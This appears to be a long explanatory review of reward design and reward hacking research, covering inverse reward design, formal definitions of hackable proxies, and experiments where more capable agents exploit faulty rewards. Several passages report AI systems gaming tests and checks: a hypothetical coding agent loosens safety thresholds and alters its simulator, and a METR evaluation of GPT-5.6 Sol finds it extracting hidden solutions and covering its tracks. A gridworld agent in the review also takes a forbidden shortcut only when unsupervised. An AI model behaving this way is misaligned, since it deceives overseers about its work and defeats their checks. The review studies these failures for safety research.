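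In the first study, 30 people recruited online set the weights for five grid maps by moving sliders. In the second, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it much easier.

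The paper also reports a comparison that separates the effect of inference from the effect of dividing the work. When the agent treated a jointly designed reward as evidence instead of following it literally, its regret on the grid maps fell. This result, obtained with rewards that people wrote, supports the basic idea of inverse reward design. Inference helped even though the agent planned for expected value, because the designers had already dealt with every terrain in the new maps and the agent could correct the weights on those terrains.

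Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains the task was easy either way, and with all five each map was as hard as the whole problem. Across further tests that varied the number and difficulty of the maps, separate design reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent on average. The reduction in time was not significant with three, seven or nine maps.

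Unlike real designers, the participants were shown the path the robot should take. They had to find numbers that produced that path, but did not have to decide what they wanted. The method also assumes that each reward is independent of the others given the true objective, so it is vulnerable to repeated mistakes like Alice's with the mud.

### Looking for environments where the reward fails

A designer may test a reward in many environments and still miss one where it fails. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) proposed that the program search for such environments during development. It keeps a belief about the true reward, searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where the designer's response would be most informative, and asks the designer to revise the reward there.

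This can reveal preferences that questions about a fixed training map can't. Suppose a robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and can show Alice a map where the 4-step route crosses lava and the 6-step route avoids it. She chooses between a reward that leads the robot across the lava and one that leads it around. With the values from the earlier example and β = 1, her choice gives the robot about 0.998 bits of information, almost all of the 1 bit it is missing. The robot then knows whether Alice minds lava, so it no longer needs to avoid it as a precaution.

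He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward has six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. They compared environments chosen by the program with random ones and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to significantly lower regret. Some of these environments looked easy, including a road with only two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

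They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards, with four rounds for each way of choosing environments. Nobody knew the true objective here, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and driving off the road. Rewards designed with the environments the program chose led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The count misses some bad driving, such as tailgating. In several of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke no rules but barely avoided a collision.

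The search takes a lot of computation because, in every round, the program has to plan with each sampled reward in each candidate environment. With 500 rewards and 100 environments, that would be 50,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve theirs in large batches because they had simple equations for the car's motion. They write that simply running reinforcement learning inside the inference would be intractable, and they leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

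The program also can't propose a lava map unless someone has put lava in the simulator. As He and Dragan note, the method works best when the development environments include every situation the robot will meet later, and otherwise it may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. It helps a designer who could have thought of lava but didn't test it, rather than one like Alice, who never considered lava.

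### Written rewards as one kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalised the model of the designer so that an agent can learn from many things people do. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options, and link each option to some robot behaviour ψ(c). The probability that a person with true reward r chooses c is then

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c))).

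Writing a proxy reward is one case among many:

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a proxy reward | Written a different one | The behaviour each would lead to in training |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping there and finishing its planned route |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | The routes that fit each instruction |
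| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The two routes |

The second column matters for the same reason as in the earlier apple example. A robot that stands still obeys an instruction to keep out of the water, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

The same formula describes all these choices, so the agent can combine the evidence from them by multiplying. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance the efficiency of its path against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible weightings and a proxy that worked in two training environments. Many weightings fitted the proxy equally well, and some of these led to poor paths in two new environments. After a person improved one path and chose between two others, every remaining weighting led to the right path in all four environments. The example had a known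 answer and no errors in the person's choices, so it shows how the evidence combines but not how often people would provide it correctly.

They also justify the formula. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average, the exponential formula is the distribution that adds the least further information. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β. In the grass example with β = 1, a designer who minds grass falls short by about 0.27 points on average. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about the designer's mistakes, but a weaker one when researchers know, for example, that many people forget how rewards add up over time.

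The wider approach also creates more ways to misread people. If someone trips over a robot's power cable and the robot treats this as a decision to switch it off, it will conclude that its planned route was very bad. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Learned reward models and language models

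When developers train a chatbot from human feedback, they usually fit a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's comparisons between them. Nobody writes this reward by hand, but it is still a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats learned and hand-written rewards alike. It defines the gap between the proxy R̂ and the true reward R* as

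Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a),

and aims to weaken the agent's learning wherever this gap is likely to be large. The agent cannot observe R*, so it has to estimate where that is. The size of the gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. Adding 100 to every proxy reward would make it large everywhere, although in a task of fixed length this would not change which policy is best.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a few example comparisons along with the answers it has to judge. For each pair of answers, it produces a Beta distribution over the probability that one is better, instead of a single number. If the distribution's two parameters are 8 and 2, its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is about 0.12. If they are 80 and 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.04. A developer could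 use this difference to tell a well-supported judgement from a guess. The model's evidence is a set of comparisons rather than a reward that someone wrote for a known environment.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper, proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that this kind of uncertainty has had modest benefits for language models so far. It reviews earlier work on learning from preferences and finds that researchers had used only coarse estimates of uncertainty in this setting. A common alternative is to start from a language model that already performs well and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. This is similar to a robot in Lavaland falling back on what it did in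 training, and it requires the original behaviour to be good.

An instruction to a language model is also a choice among sentences, so the formula of Jeon and colleagues could in principle apply to it. A developer would need a list of other instructions the user might have given and a prediction of what the model would have done given each. The calculation would sum over these instructions as the earlier one sums over proxies, but with far more terms. Jeon and colleagues' experiments on combining and choosing kinds of feedback used a robot arm and grids, so they don't show whether such a calculation would work for language.

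### When the truth is not among the candidates

An agent's uncertainty protects it only if the rewards it considers possible include one close to the true objective. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where they did not. The simulated designer's true reward depended on combinations of features, much as a traveller might mind a stop more on an overnight flight, but the agent assumed that each feature counted separately. As the agent received answers, its uncertainty fell to a low level but its regret in new environments stayed high, because it had become confident in a wrong reward.

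Being certain of the wrong reward is worse than being ignorant, because the method's safeguards depend on the agent's uncertainty. A worst-case planner considers only the rewards it still believes possible. The expected information gain from a question can't exceed the agent's current uncertainty, so an agent that is already certain has no reason to ask anything. The brightness robot would never show Alice a map with lava, because it would already be sure of her answer.

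Designers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a wider set of candidate rewards. In the same experiment, when the agent considered rewards with hundreds of combined terms, it learned the true objective well enough to achieve low regret, even though the designer only had to answer questions about simple weighted sums. The candidates don't have to name every danger either, since the Lavaland robot could avoid lava without a category for it. But someone has to choose the features, and a wider set takes more evidence and computation to narrow down.

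A designer who notices that a feature is missing can add it later. Jerry He and Anca Dragan describe how the agent would then recalculate its beliefs from every reward it has received, with the new feature included. The designer has to notice the gap, though, because the agent can't discover it from its own uncertainty.

The best reply is to choose questions in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's doubts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. The designer provides a proxy reward but no prior. The program trains an agent on the proxy and asks a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. It then learns a correction g, so that the new reward is

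R̂(s, a, s′) = R_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

and repeats the process with an agent trained on the corrected reward.

Suppose the proxy ignores lava and gives −4 to the short route across it and −6 to the long route round it. The agent takes the short route, while the reference policy takes the long one, which the person prefers. The correction could match this preference by raising the reward for the long route or lowering the reward for the short one. The method tends to lower it, because many known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that was too high for something undesirable. It also discourages changes where the proxy already matches the person's preferences. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still learn when the proxy is wrong in some other way.

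The comparison with the reference policy happens even if the program is certain that the lava route is better. An optional step chooses comparisons by uncertainty, but the basic method does not need it. The method also drops the assumption that the proxy works well in training, so it can start from a reward as poor as P25's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on a set of tasks designed to produce reward hacking. They report that it consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good behaviour. They simulated the preferences with a standard formula in which a person is more likely to prefer the route with the higher true reward. These tests therefore leave out systematic human error, as do those of active inverse reward design.

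The method needs a person who can recognise bad behaviour and a reference policy that provides a useful contrast. It also does not meet the original aim for Alice's robot, which was to be careful on terrain that nobody had thought about. The repaired reward penalises lava only after an agent has driven through it, at least in simulation, and a person has judged the result.

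## Do more capable agents make a wrong reward more costly?

A flaw in a reward does harm only if the agent finds it, so the harm from a designer's mistake also depends on the agent. Two claims about this seem to conflict. Sorg argues that as an agent becomes less limited, the designer gains less from giving it a reward other than the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues argue that specifying a task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

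### Two different comparisons

Write V(G, R) for the designer's average score when agent G has reward R, and R_O for the reward that copies the true objective. Sorg's claim is about the gain from the best available reward:

gain = max V(G, R) − V(G, R_O),

where the designer chooses R afresh for each agent. The claim of Krakovna and colleagues is about the loss from a particular mistaken reward, R̂, which stays the same as the agent improves:

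loss = V(G, R_O) − V(G, R̂).

An unlimited agent rewarded with the true objective already gets the highest possible score, so the gain is zero. The loss is zero only if R̂ leads to equally good behaviour. For a limited agent, the loss can be negative, since a reward that differs from the objective may help it. The claims are compatible because Sorg's designer knows the objective and adjusts the reward to suit a known limit, while the other designer has made a mistake.

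The loss from a wrong reward doesn't have to grow steadily with ability. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over. Flipping is easier than stacking, so even a clumsy agent can find this loophole, and a more dexterous one would do no worse at the intended task. Greater ability increases the loss mainly when the loophole is harder to find or use than the intended solution.

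### A reward that outlasts the limit it was chosen for

A well-chosen reward can also become a mistake if the designer keeps it after improving the agent. In the Fish-or-Bait task, the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because the agent learns to fish too late to benefit. With this reward, a better learner that can fish from the first step would still eat worms, scoring about 0.04 × 25,000 = 1,000.

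Figures in Sorg's thesis can be used to estimate the score of an agent that fished for all 25,000 steps. The original learner takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and by step 26,000 its total has passed the roughly 1,040 points of an agent that eats only worms. If the learner earned all of its points in the last 14,000 steps, it earned about 0.074 per step. At that rate, 25,000 steps of fishing would score about 1,850.

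| Agent, over 25,000 steps | Reward chosen for the slow learner | True objective as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish | About 1,000 | Slightly less |
| Can fish from the start | About 1,000 | About 1,850 |

These figures are rough arithmetic from the crossover point, not results from the thesis. They suggest that a reward which helped the slow learner a little would cut the fast learner's score by almost half. The reward would also stop helping the original agent if it lived longer. Over 50,000 steps, that agent would score about 2,000 by eating worms, compared with about 2,800 if it spent the first 12,000 steps learning to fish.

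Some rewards remain suitable when the limit disappears. The reward designed for longer-lived agents penalises eating worms, and an agent that could already fish wouldn't need that penalty but would still fish. A reward remains suitable if the best behaviour under it is also the best under the true objective, which potential-based shaping guarantees.

A designer can also base the reward directly on the agent's weakness. In the Dark Room, the agent receives a penalty where its predictions often fail. The penalty is computed from a running average of the agent's errors. If the agent gives an event a probability of 0.9, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the event happens and −0.9 when it doesn't. If the event happens 90 percent of the time, the average error is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. An agent with a correct model would therefore get almost no penalty, even in an unpredictable world, and the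 designer wouldn't have to remove the penalty.

The novelty bonus in the corridors lacks this property because it stays the same however good the agent's model is. It is weighted almost seven times as heavily as eating, so it would probably distract a bird that could remember where it had looked for worms.

### When raising a proxy can lower the true objective

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when a proxy could lead an agent astray. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its value under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

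J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function is hackable if an agent could switch from one policy to another that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the other two, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, because the proxy leaves some choices tied but never reverses the owner's ranking.

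This changes if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

- Clean the kitchen and nothing else. The proxy value is 0 and the true value is 1.
- Clean the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise do nothing. The proxy value is 0.1 and the true value is 0.1.

The policy that is worse for the owner now scores higher on the proxy. Without randomness, cleaning only the kitchen scored the same as doing nothing, and this tie was harmless. A small chance of cleaning the attic breaks the tie in favour of doing almost nothing.

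The same argument applies whenever a proxy rates policies A and B equally but the designer prefers B. If some third policy has a higher proxy value, mixing a small enough chance of it into A raises A's proxy value above B's, while the designer still prefers B. If no policy has a higher proxy value, mixing a small enough chance of a lower-valued one into B drops B's proxy value below A's, and the designer again still prefers B. An unhackable proxy must therefore either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same value.

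This short proof assumes that the agent can choose between whole policies at random before it starts. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise separately in each state. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

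For a finite set of policies, every true objective has at least one unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy its ranking, provided the policies differ in what they do. But a proxy that is safe for one set may not be safe for a larger one. In another version of the example, cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, every choice gets the same proxy score, so the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. With a larger battery, the robot could clean the attic and the bedroom instead of the kitchen, which would raise its proxy score from 1 to 2 but lower its true score from 3 to 2.5.

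Adding policies can create such reversals but can't remove any, which gives a formal version of the claim by Krakovna and colleagues. However, this only establishes what could happen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is hackable once random policies are allowed, yet a robot that maximised it would still clean two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition also counts reversals that an agent is unlikely to encounter, and treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster.

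### How much a proxy would have to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* when the loss would be catastrophic. They study "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

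One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to recent reports of agents that modified tests to score better on benchmarks. An incompetent agent could hardly cause such a disaster, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

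They define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher baseline is the best average score of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. The lower baseline is the designer's average score when a highly capable agent maximises a reward that contains no information about what the designer wants. An outcome is catastrophic if the designer's average score falls below a threshold between these baselines.

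Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true objective to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an uninformed reward would achieve:

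D = v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε)),

where v is the threshold and ε is the average true reward under the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation.

A simplified version of their proof explains the formula. Suppose the possible outcomes are divided among 1,000 boxes, and one outcome in 100 is safe. Only one box will open, and the designer must write the proxy without knowing which. The agent will take the outcome in that box with the highest proxy reward. To have at least an even chance of a safe result, the designer must give a safe outcome the highest proxy reward in about half of the boxes. With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this takes at least 2.3 bits per box on average, or about 2,300 bits in total. The total is so large because most of the information is about boxes that will stay closed.

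With a million boxes, the total would be about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. The conclusion that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on much larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome, meaning a complete record of what the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. D would be that large only if safe outcomes were so rare that finding one by chance was like guessing terabytes of data, and the theorem does not establish that they are.

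It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Inverse reward design assumes almost the opposite, since a single weight determines the value of lava on every route the robot could take. Human preferences probably lie in between, and the less regular they are, the more a designer has to specify.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where everything in a group has the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. They argue that this is unlikely to solve the problem, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances and the designer would still need a long list of alternatives. But the extension leaves out rules that cover many groups at once, such as a dislike of blackouts in almost any future, whatever else happens in it. The researchers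 leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

The theorem applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, so it does not cover an agent that keeps asking questions, as in active inverse reward design. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when developers stop training a system and deploy it with fixed parameters, since the system is then no longer explicitly optimising a reward.

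### Why a limited agent can make a poor proxy useful

They also prove that limiting an agent can turn a poor proxy into a useful one. The limited agent chooses among policies that initially look equally good, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), rather than always choosing the policy with the best score. At λ = 0 every policy is equally likely, and as λ grows the agent chooses the highest-scoring policies more often.

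Suppose there are 1,000 policies. For 899 of them, the proxy score and the true score are both 0, and for another 100, both are 1. The last policy exploits a loophole and has a proxy score of 2 but a true score of −10.

| λ | Chance of using the loophole | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −9.95 |

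The proxy score rises throughout, while the true score improves at first and then collapses. At λ = 1 the agent mostly benefits from the many good policies, but it later settles on the one bad policy with a higher proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however tight the limit on how much information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit, used with some positive λ, will beat the best uninformed policy. This holds only if some policies that looked equally good beforehand turn out to be better than others. The law doesn't show how to find the right λ or guarantee a large improvement. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early.

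This reverses the optimal reward problem. The designer makes up for a poor reward by limiting the agent, and so gives up some of what a more capable agent could have done.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how performance on the true objective changes as agents become more capable. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. They varied the agents' ability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

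In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true score. In four of those five, the score fell suddenly at a certain size, which the researchers called a phase transition.

One of these cases involved cars joining a highway. The true objective included a short average journey time, but the proxy replaced this with average speed. Small networks learned to let the cars they controlled merge, which slightly slowed the traffic, while larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp.

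Suppose ten cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if no one joins, but everyone travels at 25 if an eleventh car merges. The average speed is 25 if the eleventh car merges, but (10 × 30 + 0) / 11 = 27.3 if it is stopped, even though its driver never gets onto the highway. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no warning that a larger network would block them.

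In the COVID task, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resist restrictions when they see few signs of infection. The policy worked well for health and the economy, so it counts as a failure only if the true objective includes political cost.

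In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the player's plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true objective, because they flew more skilfully and earned points by surviving long enough to pass checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane safely at the start of the level.

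The type of mistake may also matter. Four proxies included the right concerns but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these caused the true score to fall as networks grew. The true score also fell with three of the four proxies that used a different set of concerns from the true objective, and with the one that measured traffic only near the merge. Nine proxies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers built all of them to be faulty, so the results don't show how often ordinary mistakes become harmful.

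Different kinds of ability can also affect the true score differently. For one Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true score, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic task, more precise control lowered the true score and left the proxy score about the same. In the COVID task, more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect.

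### Finding a loophole and choosing to use it

These agents learned only from their proxy rewards, so training did not discourage them from using loopholes that increased those rewards. The differences between small and large networks therefore mostly reflect which strategies they could find and carry out. The developers of a language model, however, can also train it not to use some of the loopholes it finds.

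The rate at which a model exploits tests is the chance that it finds a workable loophole multiplied by the chance that it uses one it has found. A model that finds loopholes in 20 percent of tasks and uses half of them exploits 10 percent of tasks, and so does a model that finds them in 40 percent and uses a quarter. The overall rate doesn't show that the second model is better at finding loopholes but less likely to use them.

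A June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR handled cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its ReAct agent harness, the software through which a model carries out the tasks.

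Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol included more than 100 coding tasks, and that METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored that way, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. With cheating counted as success, it rose to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, and that METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

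OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. But Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges cases of cheating.

The 11.3-hour estimate is about the same as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as Transformer points out. If METR detected less cheating by Opus 4.6 under comparable conditions, this would suggest that Sol was more inclined to cheat, not just more capable. But the estimate may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks even if it hadn't cheated on them. Sol may also have been better at finding loopholes without being better at the tasks themselves. And METR can count only the cheating it detects, so a model that hid its cheating better would appear to cheat less.

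Researchers could separate a model's ability to exploit loopholes from its tendency to do so by running the same tasks twice. In the first set of runs, they would measure ability by telling the model to exploit any loophole it could find. In the second, they would give it ordinary instructions and count how often it exploited loopholes anyway. If newer models found more loopholes in the first set but exploited no more in the second, their developers would have kept the tendency from rising as ability grew.

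METR's test score is also not the reward that OpenAI used to train Sol, so the test shows specification gaming but not which reward, if any, taught the model to cheat. But a developer could easily train a model on such a score. If an automatic search for rewards counted every passed test as a success, it would favour cheating, much as the search for quicker trips favoured driving on the shoulder. METR could exclude the runs with cheating only because it examined how the model had passed.

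## What the idea of specification gaming owes to the two accounts

METR's difficulty in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of what AI safety researchers have called specification gaming since at least 2018. Both academic accounts study the gap between rewards and what the designer wants, which makes specification gaming possible. Both also predate every use of the term described below, but that doesn't show that the term grew out of them.

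The simplest of three plausible histories is that the idea of specification gaming came directly from research on reward design. Singh, Lewis and Barto separated the agent's reward from the true objective in 2009. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their definition of the reward design problem in 2017, researchers at DeepMind cited that work the same year, and one of those researchers then published a list of examples with "specification gaming" in its title. If this history is right, "specification gaming" is a catchier name for something reward design researchers had already worked out.

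The idea of specification gaming could also have come from practical experience. Programmers had been telling stories about it since the 1990s, and people worried about AI safety had their own reasons for collecting them. People can notice that a robot has found a loophole without a theory of limited agents. In the optimal reward problem, the designer deliberately chooses a reward that differs from what they want and benefits from the difference, so the agent isn't exploiting a loophole.

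The two could also have developed separately and merged later. Inverse reward design is the obvious place for them to have merged, because it applies a definition from reward design to a safety problem.

These histories imply different citations. If the idea came from reward design, the early safety papers should cite that work, or at least use an idea specific to it, such as fitting a reward to an agent's limits. If the origins were separate, those papers should credit other sources. If the two lines of work merged, papers that draw on both should start to appear around 2017.

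### Reward hacking in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about AI accidents, two of which start with a wrong objective. A negative side effect happens when the objective leaves out something that matters. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. Reward hacking happens when the agent maximises the objective in an easy way that defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

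They described such solutions as "valid in some literal sense" but not what the designer intended, and they used the word "gamed" for what the agent does to the objective. The later definition of specification gaming adds little to this description.

Amodei and colleagues drew on several sources. One was theoretical work on wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Another was Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, if a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot might pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned advertising systems that show popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, and an evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to keep time but became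 a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

None of the paper's 170 references is to Sorg or to the work of Singh and colleagues on rewards. The closest include a paper on intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning, cited for a measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, and Sutton and Barto's textbook, cited for an exploration method.

Amodei and colleagues also wrote that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives than on problems that arise during learning. They may not have known about the reward design research, or they may have thought it concerned a different problem. The second view would have had some basis, because Sorg had set aside the case that interested them, in which the designer gets the objective wrong.

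The two groups sometimes started from the same observation. Like Sorg, Amodei and colleagues discussed the convention that rewards come from the environment, and noted that a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute them. Sorg treated this as a design choice, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a capable enough agent could tamper with the hardware.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closest to the optimal reward problem in its discussion of scalable oversight. Suppose a person can judge a cleaning robot accurately by inspecting the office in detail, but only has time to do so occasionally. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the person's verdict, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it with less effort. This easily checked signal then guides the robot from moment to moment while the accurate score arrives rarely, much as hunger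 and thirst guide an animal towards reproductive success.

But the easily obtained signal is useful here because it predicts the accurate one. In the optimal reward problem, the reward doesn't have to predict anything, as the fishing task showed. If Amodei and colleagues had taken their ideas from work on that problem, this would have been a natural place to cite it.

The examples cited for specification gaming are older than either academic account. The cited works on evolved circuits date from 1997 and 2002, and Randløv and Alstrøm published the circling bicycle example in 1998.

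### Inverse reward design draws on both

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the definition of the reward design problem from a 2010 version of "Where Do Rewards Come From?" and cited Sorg's work with Singh and Lewis on searching for good rewards. They said their own problem differed in that "the system designer is the bounded agent."

The 2017 paper "Inverse Reward Design" takes much of its vocabulary from the safety researchers. It credits Amodei and colleagues with the term "negative side effect" and applies it to Alice's robot in the lava. It credits "reward hacking" less directly, introducing it a few lines later as another way for reward design to fail. Its examples of reward hacking are the boat race and a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. The vacuum cleaner comes from the AI textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, and Russell also co-wrote the 2017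 paper. The paper names its two simpler test conditions in Lavaland after negative side effects and reward hacking.

Academic work on limited agents supplied the formal definition for a safety method, which academics at Berkeley described and tested using terms from safety researchers.

There may also be a more specific debt. Amodei and colleagues suggested, as one defence against side effects, that an agent could be uncertain about its reward function and initially believe that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the robot uncertain, but its uncertainty depends on the training environment, and its caution comes from worst-case planning rather than a pessimistic starting belief.

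Amodei and colleagues thank Hadfield-Menell for helpful discussions and cite two of his earlier papers. He may have got the suggestion from them, or they from him, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which.

### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several of these problems into small test environments. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, and three of them, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had given detailed feedback on "Concrete Problems."

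Each environment is a grid of at most 10 × 10 squares with two scoring functions. The agent learns from the reward function, R, while the researchers judge its behaviour with a performance function, R*, which the agent never observes. Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ. They chose the second term because the mismatch simulates an incomplete description of what a designer wants.

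They trained two standard learning algorithms on each environment for a million steps. In the four specification problems below, both algorithms collected high rewards but did badly on the hidden score.

| Task | What the reward counts | What the hidden score counts | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal with a box in the way | Getting there quickly | The same, minus 5 or 10 for pushing the box against a wall or into a corner | To ignore whether they could move the box back |
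| Reach a goal without using a forbidden shortcut | Getting there quickly, minus 30 for the shortcut if a supervisor is present | The same, but with the penalty whether or not a supervisor is present | To take the shortcut when no supervisor is present |
| Sail clockwise round a track | 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction | Net clockwise progress | To move back and forth on one tile |
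| Water tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that really have water | To step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |

The sailing task is a simplified version of the CoastRunners boat race. Each attempt lasts 100 steps. An agent that moves on and off one arrow tile enters it 50 times and earns 150 points, or 50 after losing 1 point per step. Sailing round the track earns the same amount, but moving back and forth makes almost no net progress.

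Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based. This explains the fault but doesn't fix it, because a potential that depended only on the boat's position would give no net reward for moving back and forth, but also none for a complete lap, which ends where it began.

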